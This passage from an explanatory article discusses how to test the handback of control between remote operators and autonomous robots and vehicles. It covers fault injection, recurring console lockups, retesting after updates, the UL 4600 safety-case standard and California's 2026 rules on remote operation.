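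The trials must also represent the robot's real work. Suppose a company's robots make 2,000 handbacks a day, and 1 in 50 happens on a wet slope, where 10 percent fail. If the company tests only on dry, level pavement, it could have a perfect test record and still have four failures a day on wet slopes. Failures may also cluster. An average of 20 a day could mean 600 on the day of a faulty update and none for the rest of the month.

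Fault injection can make better use of a limited number of trials. If the network loses the release in 1 of every 200 returns, the company would have to wait for about 60,000 returns to see 300 cases. It can inject 300 instead. If the robot responds correctly every time, the upper bound for a bad response is 1 percent, and the bound for this failure in normal use is:

1/200 × 1/100 = 1 in 20,000 returns

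At 2,000 returns a day, that is at most one every ten days. The result depends on knowing how often the network loses a release and on injecting losses that resemble real ones. It also covers only this fault, so the company needs other evidence about faults it hasn't thought of.

### Faults that keep recurring

A recovery procedure can make a rare fault tolerable, but frequent use gives the procedure more chances to fail. Before the Nogales crash, the NTSB counted nine lockups of the pilot's console in three months. FlightGlobal gives 16 in the four months before the crash. If each lockup required a switch to the second console and the switch worked 99 times out of 100, the chance of at least one failure in 16 switches would be:

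1 − 0.99¹⁶ = about 15 percent.

The crews' earlier recoveries were a warning that the aircraft depended on a procedure meant for emergencies, but they may have made the lockups seem manageable.

If a console freezes during a trial, testers may be tempted to restart it, discard the result and run the trial again. They should record the freeze and treat a second unexplained one as a reason to postpone deployment, even if the robot stopped safely both times. After deployment, the company can set a limit based on its own calculations. If those calculations assume one freeze a month and three happen in a week, it should stop relying on the recovery until it finds the cause.

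### Retesting after updates

Test results apply to the software versions tested. A new camera driver might change the order of frames, and a new version of the console might release a lease differently. If a physical trial takes ten minutes, including putting the robot back, 300 trials take 50 hours. A company that updates its software every week will struggle to repeat them all after each update.

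The company can run the model checker and the simulated fault table after every change, then repeat the physical tests that the change could affect. It should repeat the slope tests after installing a new brake controller, but probably not after adding an icon to the console. After retraining a learned policy, it should repeat the physical tests across the full range of conditions, because the policy may have become worse in conditions the retraining didn't target.

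During an update, old and new versions of the console and the robot's software also have to work together. If three versions of each are in use, there are nine combinations to test. Rolling back also needs a test, since the old software may misread the lease record that the new software saved.

The company can then update a few robots before the rest. If each robot makes two handbacks a day, 20 robots will take about eight days to make 300. An employee should attend the robots during that period, because 300 handbacks give only weak evidence.

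### UL 4600 and California's rules

UL 4600 is a safety standard for autonomous products, including driverless cars. A company following it prepares a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. UL, the publisher, lists testing, validation of the autonomy, and interaction with people other than drivers among the standard's topics. The standard sets no pass or fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk, so a company has to justify the number of trials it runs.

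The scope text in ANSI's catalogue describes the requirements as necessary but "possibly not sufficient", and design teams are expected to add to the standard's lists of points to consider. The text that GlobalSpec reproduces excludes a human driver's vigilance and ability to accept responsibility for control from the standard's scope, but it is unclear whether this covers a remote driver. Neither the scope text nor UL's summary mentions a test of the handback.

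An independent assessor must check the safety case but can work for the company being assessed, according to Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. The company doesn't have to publish the technical evidence, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether it tested the return sequence.

California's rules are more specific about remote operation. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the rules' approval on 28 April. The California State Assembly (2026) calls them the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing in 2018.

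Under the California DMV text, a company must first test its vehicles in controlled conditions that resemble the places where it wants to use them. Before it can apply to test most vehicles without a driver on board, it must cover at least 50,000 autonomous miles on public roads with a test driver in the seat. The minimum for heavy commercial vehicles is 500,000 miles.

The safety case for driverless testing must explain when a vehicle requests help and what information the remote staff receive. It must give the average and maximum delay on the link and describe the tests that show the operation can cope with these delays. The company must also explain what happens if the link weakens or fails, and who does what once the vehicle has reached a minimal risk condition.

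Remote drivers need training and certification for each type of task. They must be able to stop the vehicle in its path and keep it there, with no functions running in autonomous mode. This requirement comes closest to a rule about the handback, because it lets a remote driver prevent the software from resuming.

None of these provisions requires a company to test the handback itself. The 50,000 miles might include very few handbacks, since the test driver in the seat can solve problems that would otherwise need a remote driver. A company must apply to change its driverless permit before it raises the vehicle's maximum speed by more than 15 mph or adds a new type of road, but new software isn't on that list.

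A regulator could close much of this gap by requiring safety cases to include fault injection results for each step of the return, with the number of trials and the software version. This would add little work for companies that already test the handback.
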